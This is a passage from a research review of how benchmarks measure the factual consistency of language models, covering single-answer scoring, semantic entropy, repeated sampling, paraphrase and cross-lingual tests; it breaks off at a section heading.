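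Their own test of short answers doesn't apply the distinction, though. It generates questions from sections of Wikipedia articles, takes the reference answer from the same section, and counts any other answer as a hallucination. A model that had learned a different account from another website would count as hallucinating. Applying the definition properly would require searching the model's training text, which many developers keep private.

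### Three models with the same score

Suppose a question has the reference answer A, but other reputable sources give B. One model has learned only A. A second has learned both answers but always gives A. A third has also learned both, and gives A in 60% of samples at temperature 1 and B in the other 40%. The second and third models can state both answers together when prompted for every account. The table shows each model's expected score on several tests.

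| Test | Knows only A | Knows both, says A | Says A 60%, B 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, marked against A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sample, marked against A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Most common of five samples, marked against A | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| At least one of five samples matches A | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Prompt asks for every account, full marks only for A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt asks for every account, marked against A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

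With greedy decoding, all three models get full marks. Sampling lowers the score of the model that varies, but some ways of combining samples hide the variation again. The chance that A is the most common of five answers is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68,$$

and with 101 samples it rises to about 0.98. Wei and colleagues sampled each question 100 times in a separate test of calibration, but they considered only the most frequent answer, which in this example would almost always be A.

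Repeatedly sampling answers to the ordinary question can't distinguish a model that has learned only A from one that has also learned B but never gives it. Asking for every account can, provided that the marking gives credit for both answers. If the judge still has only A as its reference answer, the model that has learned only A gets full marks, and the other two get none for listing A and B without choosing. SimpleQA's judge would probably mark those responses incorrect, and the revised judge would mark them "not attempted".

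The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many disputed questions it contains. If $c$ is the number of correct responses, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number not attempted, the F-score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten of which have two conflicting accounts, and a model gets 50 of the other 90 right and 40 wrong. If it gives the reference answer to all ten disputed questions, its F-score is 60%. If it reports both accounts without choosing between them, its score is 50% under SimpleQA's rules and about 53% under the revised ones. Picking one at random would give about 55%, so a developer who wanted a higher score would train the model to guess rather than report the disagreement.

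Wei and colleagues acknowledge that guessing raises a model's expected F-score whenever the guess has more than an even chance of being right. For most models the threshold is lower, because the formula implies that a guess helps if its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score, or about 26% for a model with an F-score of 53%.

They suggest an alternative that gives one point for a correct response, zero for no attempt, and a penalty of $p$ for an incorrect response. Choosing at random between two accounts then scores zero on average with $p = 1$ and loses four points on average with $p = 9$. This removes the reward for guessing. But a response that reports both accounts still earns no more than "I don't know", because the judge has nothing to check the second account against.

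### The case for single-answer marking

One advantage of using a single reference answer is that questions take less work to write, since each needs only one well-supported answer. A benchmark that accepts several accounts needs all of them, because otherwise a model loses marks for giving a genuine account that is missing from the list. Complete lists are hard to make. In the small check by Stelmakh and colleagues, people with a search engine found only about half the readings of ambiguous questions, and finding every account of a disputed fact may be no easier.

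Marking is also more reliable with one reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked responses, 100 for each of the three marks, and disagreed with the judge on only two. The judge in ElephantBench disagreed with human annotators on 7% to 10% of responses. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Wei and colleagues describe their check as informal. But a difference in this direction makes sense, because it is easier to look for one name in a response than to decide whether the response gives two accounts and presents both fairly.

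Much of this reliability comes from filtering out many of the questions that would be hard to mark. Numeric answers still caused trouble. When Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to the numeric reference answers without changing the set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose by 1.9 points, almost as much as it had gained from the removal of 101 ambiguous or disputed questions.

A single reference answer is not enough to make scores comparable between models. *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports its own runs of the test, in which models received only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Each model's share of correct answers therefore depended heavily on how willing it was to guess.

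In August 2026, after trying nine instructions on 12 models, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes and that they should give their "single best guess". The average share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 15% to below 1%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores. The new instruction allows a fairer comparison of what models can recall, but following it also means leaving out any second account. A model that might have written "1818, though Douglass himself thought 1817" would now probably write just "1818".

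Scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen quickly. In the original 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by answering 55% of questions correctly, ahead of GPT-5 with 51%. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which also scored 76.4% on FACTS Parametric. Newer models probably score higher.

These gains show that models recall more obscure facts than they used to, as long as sources agree on them. They provide little evidence about how models handle disputed facts, which the builders tried to remove. Haas and colleagues also report that models with search tools score nearly 100%. This is roughly what one would expect, since the questions were chosen because their sources agree. A search is less likely to settle a question on which sources conflict.

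Some newer tests measure part of what a single reference answer misses. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight changes of wording. Such a test would identify the model that answers A 60% of the time, but not the one that has also learned B but always answers A. ElephantBench gives full credit only to answers that include every account on its list, so it would separate that second model from the one that has learned only A. To tell all three apart, a researcher would need to run both kinds of test on the same questions.

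## Different answers from repeated sampling

A single response is one draw from a model's answer distribution. To estimate the distribution, a researcher fixes the wording and settings, draws n responses in separate conversations, groups those that mean the same thing, and divides the size of each group by n. The conversations must be separate because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. If six of ten responses give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, three give 27 August and one gives 25 August, the estimated probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

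Ten draws give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives an answer. If the true probability that it answers "the 26th" is 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so another ten draws could easily include that answer four or eight times. With 100 draws, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

### Measuring how spread out the answers are

Semantic entropy reduces the distribution to one number. If $p_c$ is the share of responses in group $c$, then

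$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c .$$

For the ten responses above, this is

$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.90,$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten matching responses would score 0, and ten different ones would score $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

Published entropy values are not always on the same scale. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which would turn 0.90 into 1.30, and *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses base 10, which would turn it into 0.39. The maximum entropy also grows with the number of responses, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of that number to keep it between 0 and 1.

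The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. A split of six, three and one scores 0.90 whether the three answers are guesses or consist of two documented accounts and an error, so the score can't be used to tell whether a question has several valid answers or the model doesn't know the answer.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but 0.33 if the first two count as one.

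Their method puts two responses in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A program attaches the question to each response, since "Paris" alone isn't a claim. DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, then checks the pair in both directions. To save time, the program compares each new response only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

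Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand and found that the program was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. At a temperature of 1.5, where many responses were nonsense, it was right only 61% of the time.

The response "26 August 1910" entails "August 1910", but not the reverse, so the two-way rule puts "August 1910" in a group of its own. This makes the model look less consistent, even though the vague response fits both dates. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which Meta's Llama 2 dated the launch of a British satellite television service to 1998 in some responses and to 1 October 1998 in others. The method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

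Another experiment used a looser rule that matches two responses if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, "August 1910" matches both the 26th and the 27th, so the groups depend on which response comes first. The table shows the effect for ten responses, of which five give the 26th, three give the 27th and two give only "August 1910".

| Rule | First response | Groups | Semantic entropy |
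|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | Any | 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| Looser rule | "26 August 1910" | 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| Looser rule | "27 August 1910" | 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| Looser rule | "August 1910" | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, both dates are grouped with the vague response, which hides the disagreement between them. Asking for the day, month and year avoids most such cases. Counting any remaining vague responses separately is safer than assigning them to a date.

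Other grouping methods also have problems. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups responses whose numbers are similar enough. Two sentences that differ only in "26" and "27" would probably count as similar, so this method could easily group together answers that give different dates.

### Using the spread to predict errors

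Kuhn and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers vary widely. They asked Meta's OPT models 8,000 closed-book trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, sampling ten responses to each. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, gave an average of 1.9 different answers to questions it got right and 3.9 to questions it got wrong.

The measures were compared by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.83, entropy without grouping (adjusted for length) 0.80, and a simple count of the different answers 0.79. Grouping helped, but the count did nearly as well.

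In *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six models and five datasets, including trivia, biology and questions people had typed into Google. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They also showed that counting responses works about as well as adding up their probabilities, so the method doesn't need token probabilities.

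One of their experiments comes close to testing long-tail questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Measuring the spread of those answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

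*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies a similar idea to longer texts without grouping whole responses. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. In the most accurate of the method's five variants, a language model checks whether each new version supports a given sentence from the original, and the sentence's score is the share of versions that don't. This variant scored 93.4 at picking out sentences with errors, compared with 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities and 73.0 for random guessing.

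If the ten responses about Mother Teresa were used as the extra versions, a sentence giving the 26th would score 0.4 and one giving the 27th would score 0.7. A true sentence can look doubtful because the model also gives a different answer.

The basic method has hardly changed since 2024. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output, keeps the two-way rule and the entropy formula and replaces only the model that judges entailment. Newer papers disagree about whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) compared having a model reason at length and state its confidence with having it produce ten separate answers, using the same amount of computation for each. Semantic entropy from the ten answers better indicated whether the model was correct.

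In contrast, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence did better than sampling on trivia questions. Agreement with three extra responses had an AUROC of 0.77 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet, while stated confidence reached 0.92 and 0.96. Three responses are few, and the models made only nine and eight errors, so this is weak evidence that stated confidence now outperforms sampling.

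### How consistent models are

Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the best calibrated model, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, so answers that appeared in about 70% of responses were right about 70% of the time. The models' stated confidence was less reliable and consistently too high.

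The test grouped answers by matching text, so a model that wrote the same date in two ways would look less consistent than it was. The test also ignored less common answers. These could have shown how often models have a regular second answer, since 100 draws are usually enough to detect one.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, used multiple-choice questions, so they didn't have to group answers. They asked open models general-knowledge questions ten times at each of three temperatures, and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine of the ten times. The table shows four of the models, with "Consistently wrong" given as a share of all questions.

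| Model | Temperature | Consistent | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 16% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 29% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 98% | 29% |

The larger models were far more consistent, and raising the temperature made little difference to them. For Llama 3 8B, the few answers that stayed the same at temperature 1 were right 94% of the time, compared with 81% at 0.3. But on a set of medical exam questions, consistent answers were generally no more accurate at higher temperatures.

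These figures probably overstate how consistent the models would be on open questions about obscure facts. A list of options rules out most answers a model might otherwise give, and some models favour an option because of its position. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The threshold is also fairly loose. A model that gives a second answer 10% of the time would pass as consistent in 74% of tests with ten responses.

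### Answers that sampling misses

If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent draws is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

An answer with a probability of 5% is therefore absent from 20 draws with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

| Probability of the answer | Missed in 10 draws | Missed in 20 draws | Missed in 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
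| 20% | 11% | 1% | Almost never | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 299 |

Even when 20 responses match, a second answer could thus have a probability as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten responses, the number in most of the experiments above, are often enough to show that a model's answers vary, but not to find every answer. A model can even encode an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 responses.

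A low temperature makes second answers much harder to find. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduces the probability of the 27th from 20% to about 1.5%. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten draws falls from 89% to 14%. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 was best for predicting errors, but that is too low for finding every answer.

Top-p sampling can remove a second answer entirely. Suppose the model gives the 26th a probability of 92% and the 27th 8%. With p at 0.9, the 26th alone reaches the cut-off, so the 27th never appears. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with this cut-off, so some of their questions with zero entropy may have had a second answer that top-p sampling removed.

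Reasoning models add another source of variation, because the reasoning they write before answering also differs between draws. *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) notes that developers recommend high temperatures for these models. The final answer can also leave out doubts that appear in the reasoning. For example, a model could weigh both of Mother Teresa's dates every time and still always answer with the 26th. The team had GPT-4.1 mini compare the certainty expressed in the reasoning and in the answer on college questions. The two differed in 52.5% of responses from Mistral's Magistral Medium and in none from Gemini 3 Pro.

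Pinhanez and colleagues describe output at temperature 0 as deterministic only "theoretically". Rounding differences can still change it. Services usually process requests from several users together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how the results are rounded. The same model with the same settings can therefore answer the same question differently when the service is busy. Different chips or software can have the same effect.

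Variation between runs at temperature 0 occurs mostly when the top answers are nearly tied. An answer with a probability of 20% may never appear if the leading one has 80%, so these runs are not a reliable sample of the answer distribution. Repeating some questions at temperature 0 does show how much variation comes from the system itself rather than from sampling.

Commercial services can also make a model look more consistent than it is. They may store responses and return them when someone repeats a question, so ten identical answers could all be copies of one sampled answer. Pinhanez and colleagues used only open models, partly for this reason.

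### Wrong answers that repeat

Agreement among a model's responses is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, because all the responses come from the same weights. If a model learned only that Mother Teresa was born on the 27th, it will probably give that date every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch errors that vary between responses, and they warn that it doesn't help with mistakes learned from training data.

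*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) studies errors that a model makes with greedy decoding and repeats in all 15 responses sampled at temperature 0.5. Across nine Llama and Qwen models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

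They then compared several ways of detecting each type of error. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. The last two methods train a classifier on the numbers a model computes internally while processing text.

| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
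| Classifier on the model's own activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Same, plus the activity of a second model reading the answer | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error, which requires all the responses to mean the same and so makes their entropy zero. The drops for the other methods are more informative. In Tan and colleagues' tests, token probabilities detected consistent errors only slightly better than chance, although *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that they could catch such errors because a model may repeat an answer while giving its words low probabilities.

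The same weakness appears on questions about popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five responses had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Average entropy was 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, so the model was nearly as consistent when it repeated a misconception as when it was right. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable, because Bang and colleagues found faults in the benchmark's marking.

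The problem also occurs in ordinary trivia. In the small 2026 comparison of stated confidence and agreement, DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra responses. Sonnet did the same with two of its eight errors. One of these repeated errors was naming the wrong boxer. In Pinhanez and colleagues' study, Mixtral consistently chose a wrong option on 29% of the general-knowledge questions, which suggests that such errors can be common.

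Reasoning before answering may make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi sampled eight responses to each problem from two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors overall, but the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. The problems were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for recall of obscure facts.

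Comparing different models can reveal some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. But models often learn from many of the same web pages, so a mistake that many sites have copied, such as the 27 August birth date, could easily appear in both.

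## Different answers when the question is put differently

Asking a question again in the same words shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. Asking it in other words can bring out an answer that almost never appears with the original wording, however many samples a researcher draws. A common measure of this is pairwise consistency, the share of pairs of prompts that get the same answer. If $n$ prompts produce each answer $c$ a total of $n_c$ times, then

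$$C = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose four paraphrases of a question get the answers A, A, B and A. These answers form six pairs, and only the three pairs of A answers match. Consistency is therefore 50%, although 75% of the answers are A.

Researchers also use other measures, which can give very different results for the same four answers. In the table, A is the reference answer and the first wording is the original.

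| Measure | Result for A, A, B, A |
|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | Yes |
| Most common answer is right | Yes |
| Right on at least one wording | Yes |
| Right on every wording | No |
| Average accuracy across wordings | 75% |
| Pairwise consistency | 50% |

### Rewording the question

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied the pairwise measure to BERT and similar early models, which fill in blanks rather than answer questions. Its dataset, ParaRel, covers 38 relations with 328 sentence patterns. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" are each followed by a blank for the TV network. The models had to choose from a list of possible answers, which makes agreement easier.

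BERT-large gave the same answer to 61.1% of pairs of differently worded questions about the same fact. It was right on the standard wording for 48.1% of facts, but right on every wording for only 29.5%. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate, so high consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. The facts came from a dataset linked to Wikipedia and were not selected for being obscure.

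Newer models also change their answers when the wording changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea et al., 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each also paraphrased five times by GPT-4o mini. The answer options stayed in the same order, and the model's most likely choice was always taken as its answer. On average, 15% to 30% of questions got more than one answer across the six wordings. The questions tested school science, common sense and reading comprehension, not long-tail facts.

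The more accurate models were also more consistent among the larger models, but less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters. Part of the reason is probably that some weak models ignored the question. Four of them had the same score as one another on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%, which is what would happen if they always picked the same option number.

Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. They argue that the paraphrases were sound because the number of different answers rose steadily as more were added, but it would also rise if the paraphrases changed the question.

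Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used free-form answers and checked the paraphrases more carefully. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic tests for a change in meaning. Human reviewers judged about 1,250 pairs and found that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset. The 13 models answered without random sampling. The table shows results for five of them on 1,129 SimpleQA questions. Each response is marked correct, incorrect or not attempted.

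| Model | Correct on the original wording | "Correct" is the most common mark | More than one mark across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 15.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.1% | 0.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1's marks varied on 30% of the questions, but its accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. These figures compare marks rather than answers, so two different wrong dates count as agreement, while a wrong date and "I don't know" count as a change. Qwen3 1.7B was almost never right, so nearly all its changes must have been between wrong answers and refusals. Llama 3.1 8B looks stable mainly because it declined to answer about 95% of the questions.

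Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model that answers a question correctly under only some wordings knows the fact but doesn't recall it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats such failures as a practical sign of unstable recall, because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact. Whether a model must answer correctly under different wordings to count as knowing a fact is a separate question.

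Faghih and colleagues tested a possible remedy, having models write paraphrases of the question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but often because they guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so a smaller share of the answers it gave were correct. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

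SimpleQA is the closest of these tests to long-tail questions, but its writers tried to exclude disputed facts. If a model changes its answer to a SimpleQA question, the change is therefore more likely to reflect an error than a second valid account of the facts.

Using a different name for the subject of a question can change the answer. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected other names for the subjects of 14,672 Wikidata facts. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which forward readers from one name to another, and kept the rest of each question the same. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

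All 13 models tested switched between right and wrong answers on some facts when the question was worded differently. Differences in spelling, punctuation and accents had the least effect, and alternative names and abbreviations had the most. The facts were a random sample rather than a long-tail set, though many probably concern little-known subjects.

The newest models still have trouble with small changes, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in families of four closely related tasks. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success across a family. The tasks aren't paraphrases of factual questions, though, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images.

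### Short and long answers

A model may give a date correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measures this with a test called SLAQ, which has 3,000 questions on 600 topics, half from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Each of 16 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered every question separately and also all five questions on a topic in a single response. The models used greedy decoding, so differences between the answers did not come from random sampling.

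Nearly every model had an agreement rate of 73% to 78%, meaning that it was right in both formats or wrong in both. Much of this agreement came from being wrong both times. SLAQ's signed score subtracts the share of questions that a model got wrong both times from the share it got right both times. If $a$ is the agreement rate and $s$ is the signed score, then

$$\text{right both times} = \frac{a+s}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong both times} = \frac{a-s}{2}.$$

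The signed scores ranged from −0.51 to −0.01. With an agreement rate of 75%, a model scoring −0.51 was right both times on 12% of questions and wrong both times on 63%. A model scoring −0.01 was right both times on 37% and wrong both times on 38%.

Two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ, such as "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other for an event that lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. Some agreement also occurs by chance. A model that is right on a random 25% of questions in each format would give two right or two wrong answers on $0.25^2 + 0.75^2$, or about 63%, of them.

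Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Almost all the models did worse in long answers than in short ones, so the format matters. But part of the fall may be because the later questions were about more obscure details.

A correct answer was also more likely after other correct answers, a pattern ul Islam and colleagues call momentum. Differences between topics could produce the same pattern, because a model that gets four facts about a popular topic right will probably get the fifth right whether or not the earlier answers influence it.

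### The user and the language

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different facts to different people. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request 100 times with a description of a different invented user. A program then scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4.

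Some of that variation would have occurred even with the same user, since the models ran at their default temperatures. As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked each model about one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times with a single user description. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar responses when the user varied, but only 14 did when similarity was measured by the overlap in the people and organisations named. The control used one user and one topic, so it is weak evidence about the other topics.

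These results don't show that models contradict themselves. Most of the topics were political, such as abortion access and border security, and a model could list many different true facts about them. Style also affects the scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler explanations with analogies. The similarity measure would also probably miss a small contradiction, such as 26 August versus 27 August.

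The language of a question can affect a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found that rewording caused much more inconsistency in other languages than in English. That paper compared wordings within each language, while more recent studies compare answers to the same question across languages.

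*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, ten times at each of two temperatures, translated the answers into English and compared their distributions. The models were "systematically unstable" across languages.

The comparison used Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 (with base-2 logarithms) for distributions that share no answers. Suppose a model gives Mother Teresa's birth date as the 26th in 90% of English responses and 60% of German ones, and as the 27th in the rest. The most common answer is the same in both languages, but the distance is 0.30. Chance also adds to the distance, because two small samples from the same distribution will rarely match exactly.

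Agreement between languages can come from shared errors, as in SLAQ. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore looks only at claims that a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it also judges correctly in the other language. Suppose a model judges 40 of 100 claims correctly in English, and in Bulgarian it judges 20 of those 40 correctly and none of the other 60. The agreement rate is 80%, because the model is right in both languages on 20 claims and wrong in both on 60, but only 50% of its correct English judgements are also correct in Bulgarian.

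A model can also look consistent because it tends to give the same answer to every question. In *SWORD* (2026), models judged whether statements were true or false in several languages, using true statements and distorted versions of them. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo judged different distorted statements correctly in Western languages than in Asian ones. Qwen3 models looked more consistent on distorted statements, but mainly because they tended to answer "False". Gemini 2.5 Flash was about equally consistent on true and distorted statements.

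von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tried to reduce the inconsistency through training, using 60,000 Wikidata facts in 12 languages. No method was best at everything. Training on correct answers raised accuracy the most, but not consistency. The method with the largest gains in consistency didn't improve free-form answers, for which a form of reinforcement learning worked better.

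These studies cover general facts rather than specifically long-tail ones. They also treat differences between answers in different languages as failures, though these can have good explanations, such as Russian and English texts tending to use different calendars for Tolstoy's birthday, as they may do. Training a model to give the same answer in every language could make it drop a second account found only in one language's texts.

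### The day of the question

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers 22 of the questions, which range from simple facts to disputed public issues such as voter ID and asylum support. Fact-checkers marked the responses by hand for accuracy, consistency and three other qualities.

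The questions were about British public life rather than long-tail facts, and many of the answers were reliable. The models were clearly inconsistent in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they gave outdated information or presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

The systems may have changed from day to day even though the wording of the questions did not. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, from NewsGuard, a company that audits chatbots for false claims, lists new reporting, system updates, location and previous conversations among the factors that can change a response. An answer may therefore differ from the previous day's because of a web page published that morning.

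The variation from day to day may also come from sampling. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer 10% of the time would, if asked once a day, do so on about seven days out of 70 without any change to the system. Asking each question many times on the same day would help to separate the effect of sampling from that of changes to the system.

### Answers to related questions

A model that gives the same answer to a question in every sample can still change it under slight pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after several other "agents" gave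 that name.

They propose neighbourhood consistency, which also takes into account how well the model answers related questions. If $\hat p^{*}$ is the share of correct responses to the main question and $\hat p_i$ is the share for the $i$th of $m$ related questions, then

$$S = \hat p^{*} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}.$$

The product is the geometric mean of the related scores, so one very weak score lowers it sharply. A model that always answers the main question correctly, and answers four related ones correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, scores 0.52, although those four average 70%.

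Xu and colleagues tested the measure on questions that four models always answered correctly. Their dataset had 2,000 questions, ranging from school science to SimpleQA, each with about eight related questions. In one set of tests, where other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed misleading facts, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points for the 35% of questions with the highest neighbourhood scores and by 23 to 29 points for the 35% with the lowest. The score can therefore be used to tell apart answers that look equally secure under repeated sampling.

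The measure counts correct answers and, despite its name, doesn't check whether they are consistent with one another. It needs a reference answer to every related question, and a fact with two accounts may need two sets of reference answers. Related questions can still help researchers interpret a model's answers about a disputed fact. If a model sometimes gives 27 August as Mother Teresa's birth date, a researcher could ask when she was baptised. If the model gives 27 August again, it may have been giving her baptism date as her birth date. The researcher could also ask how many days after her 87th birthday she died. The answer is ten if she was born on the 26th and nine if she was born on the 27th, so a model that gives the 26th as her birth date and then answers "nine" has probably drawn on both accounts, though it may have miscounted.

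### When a changed answer is a second account

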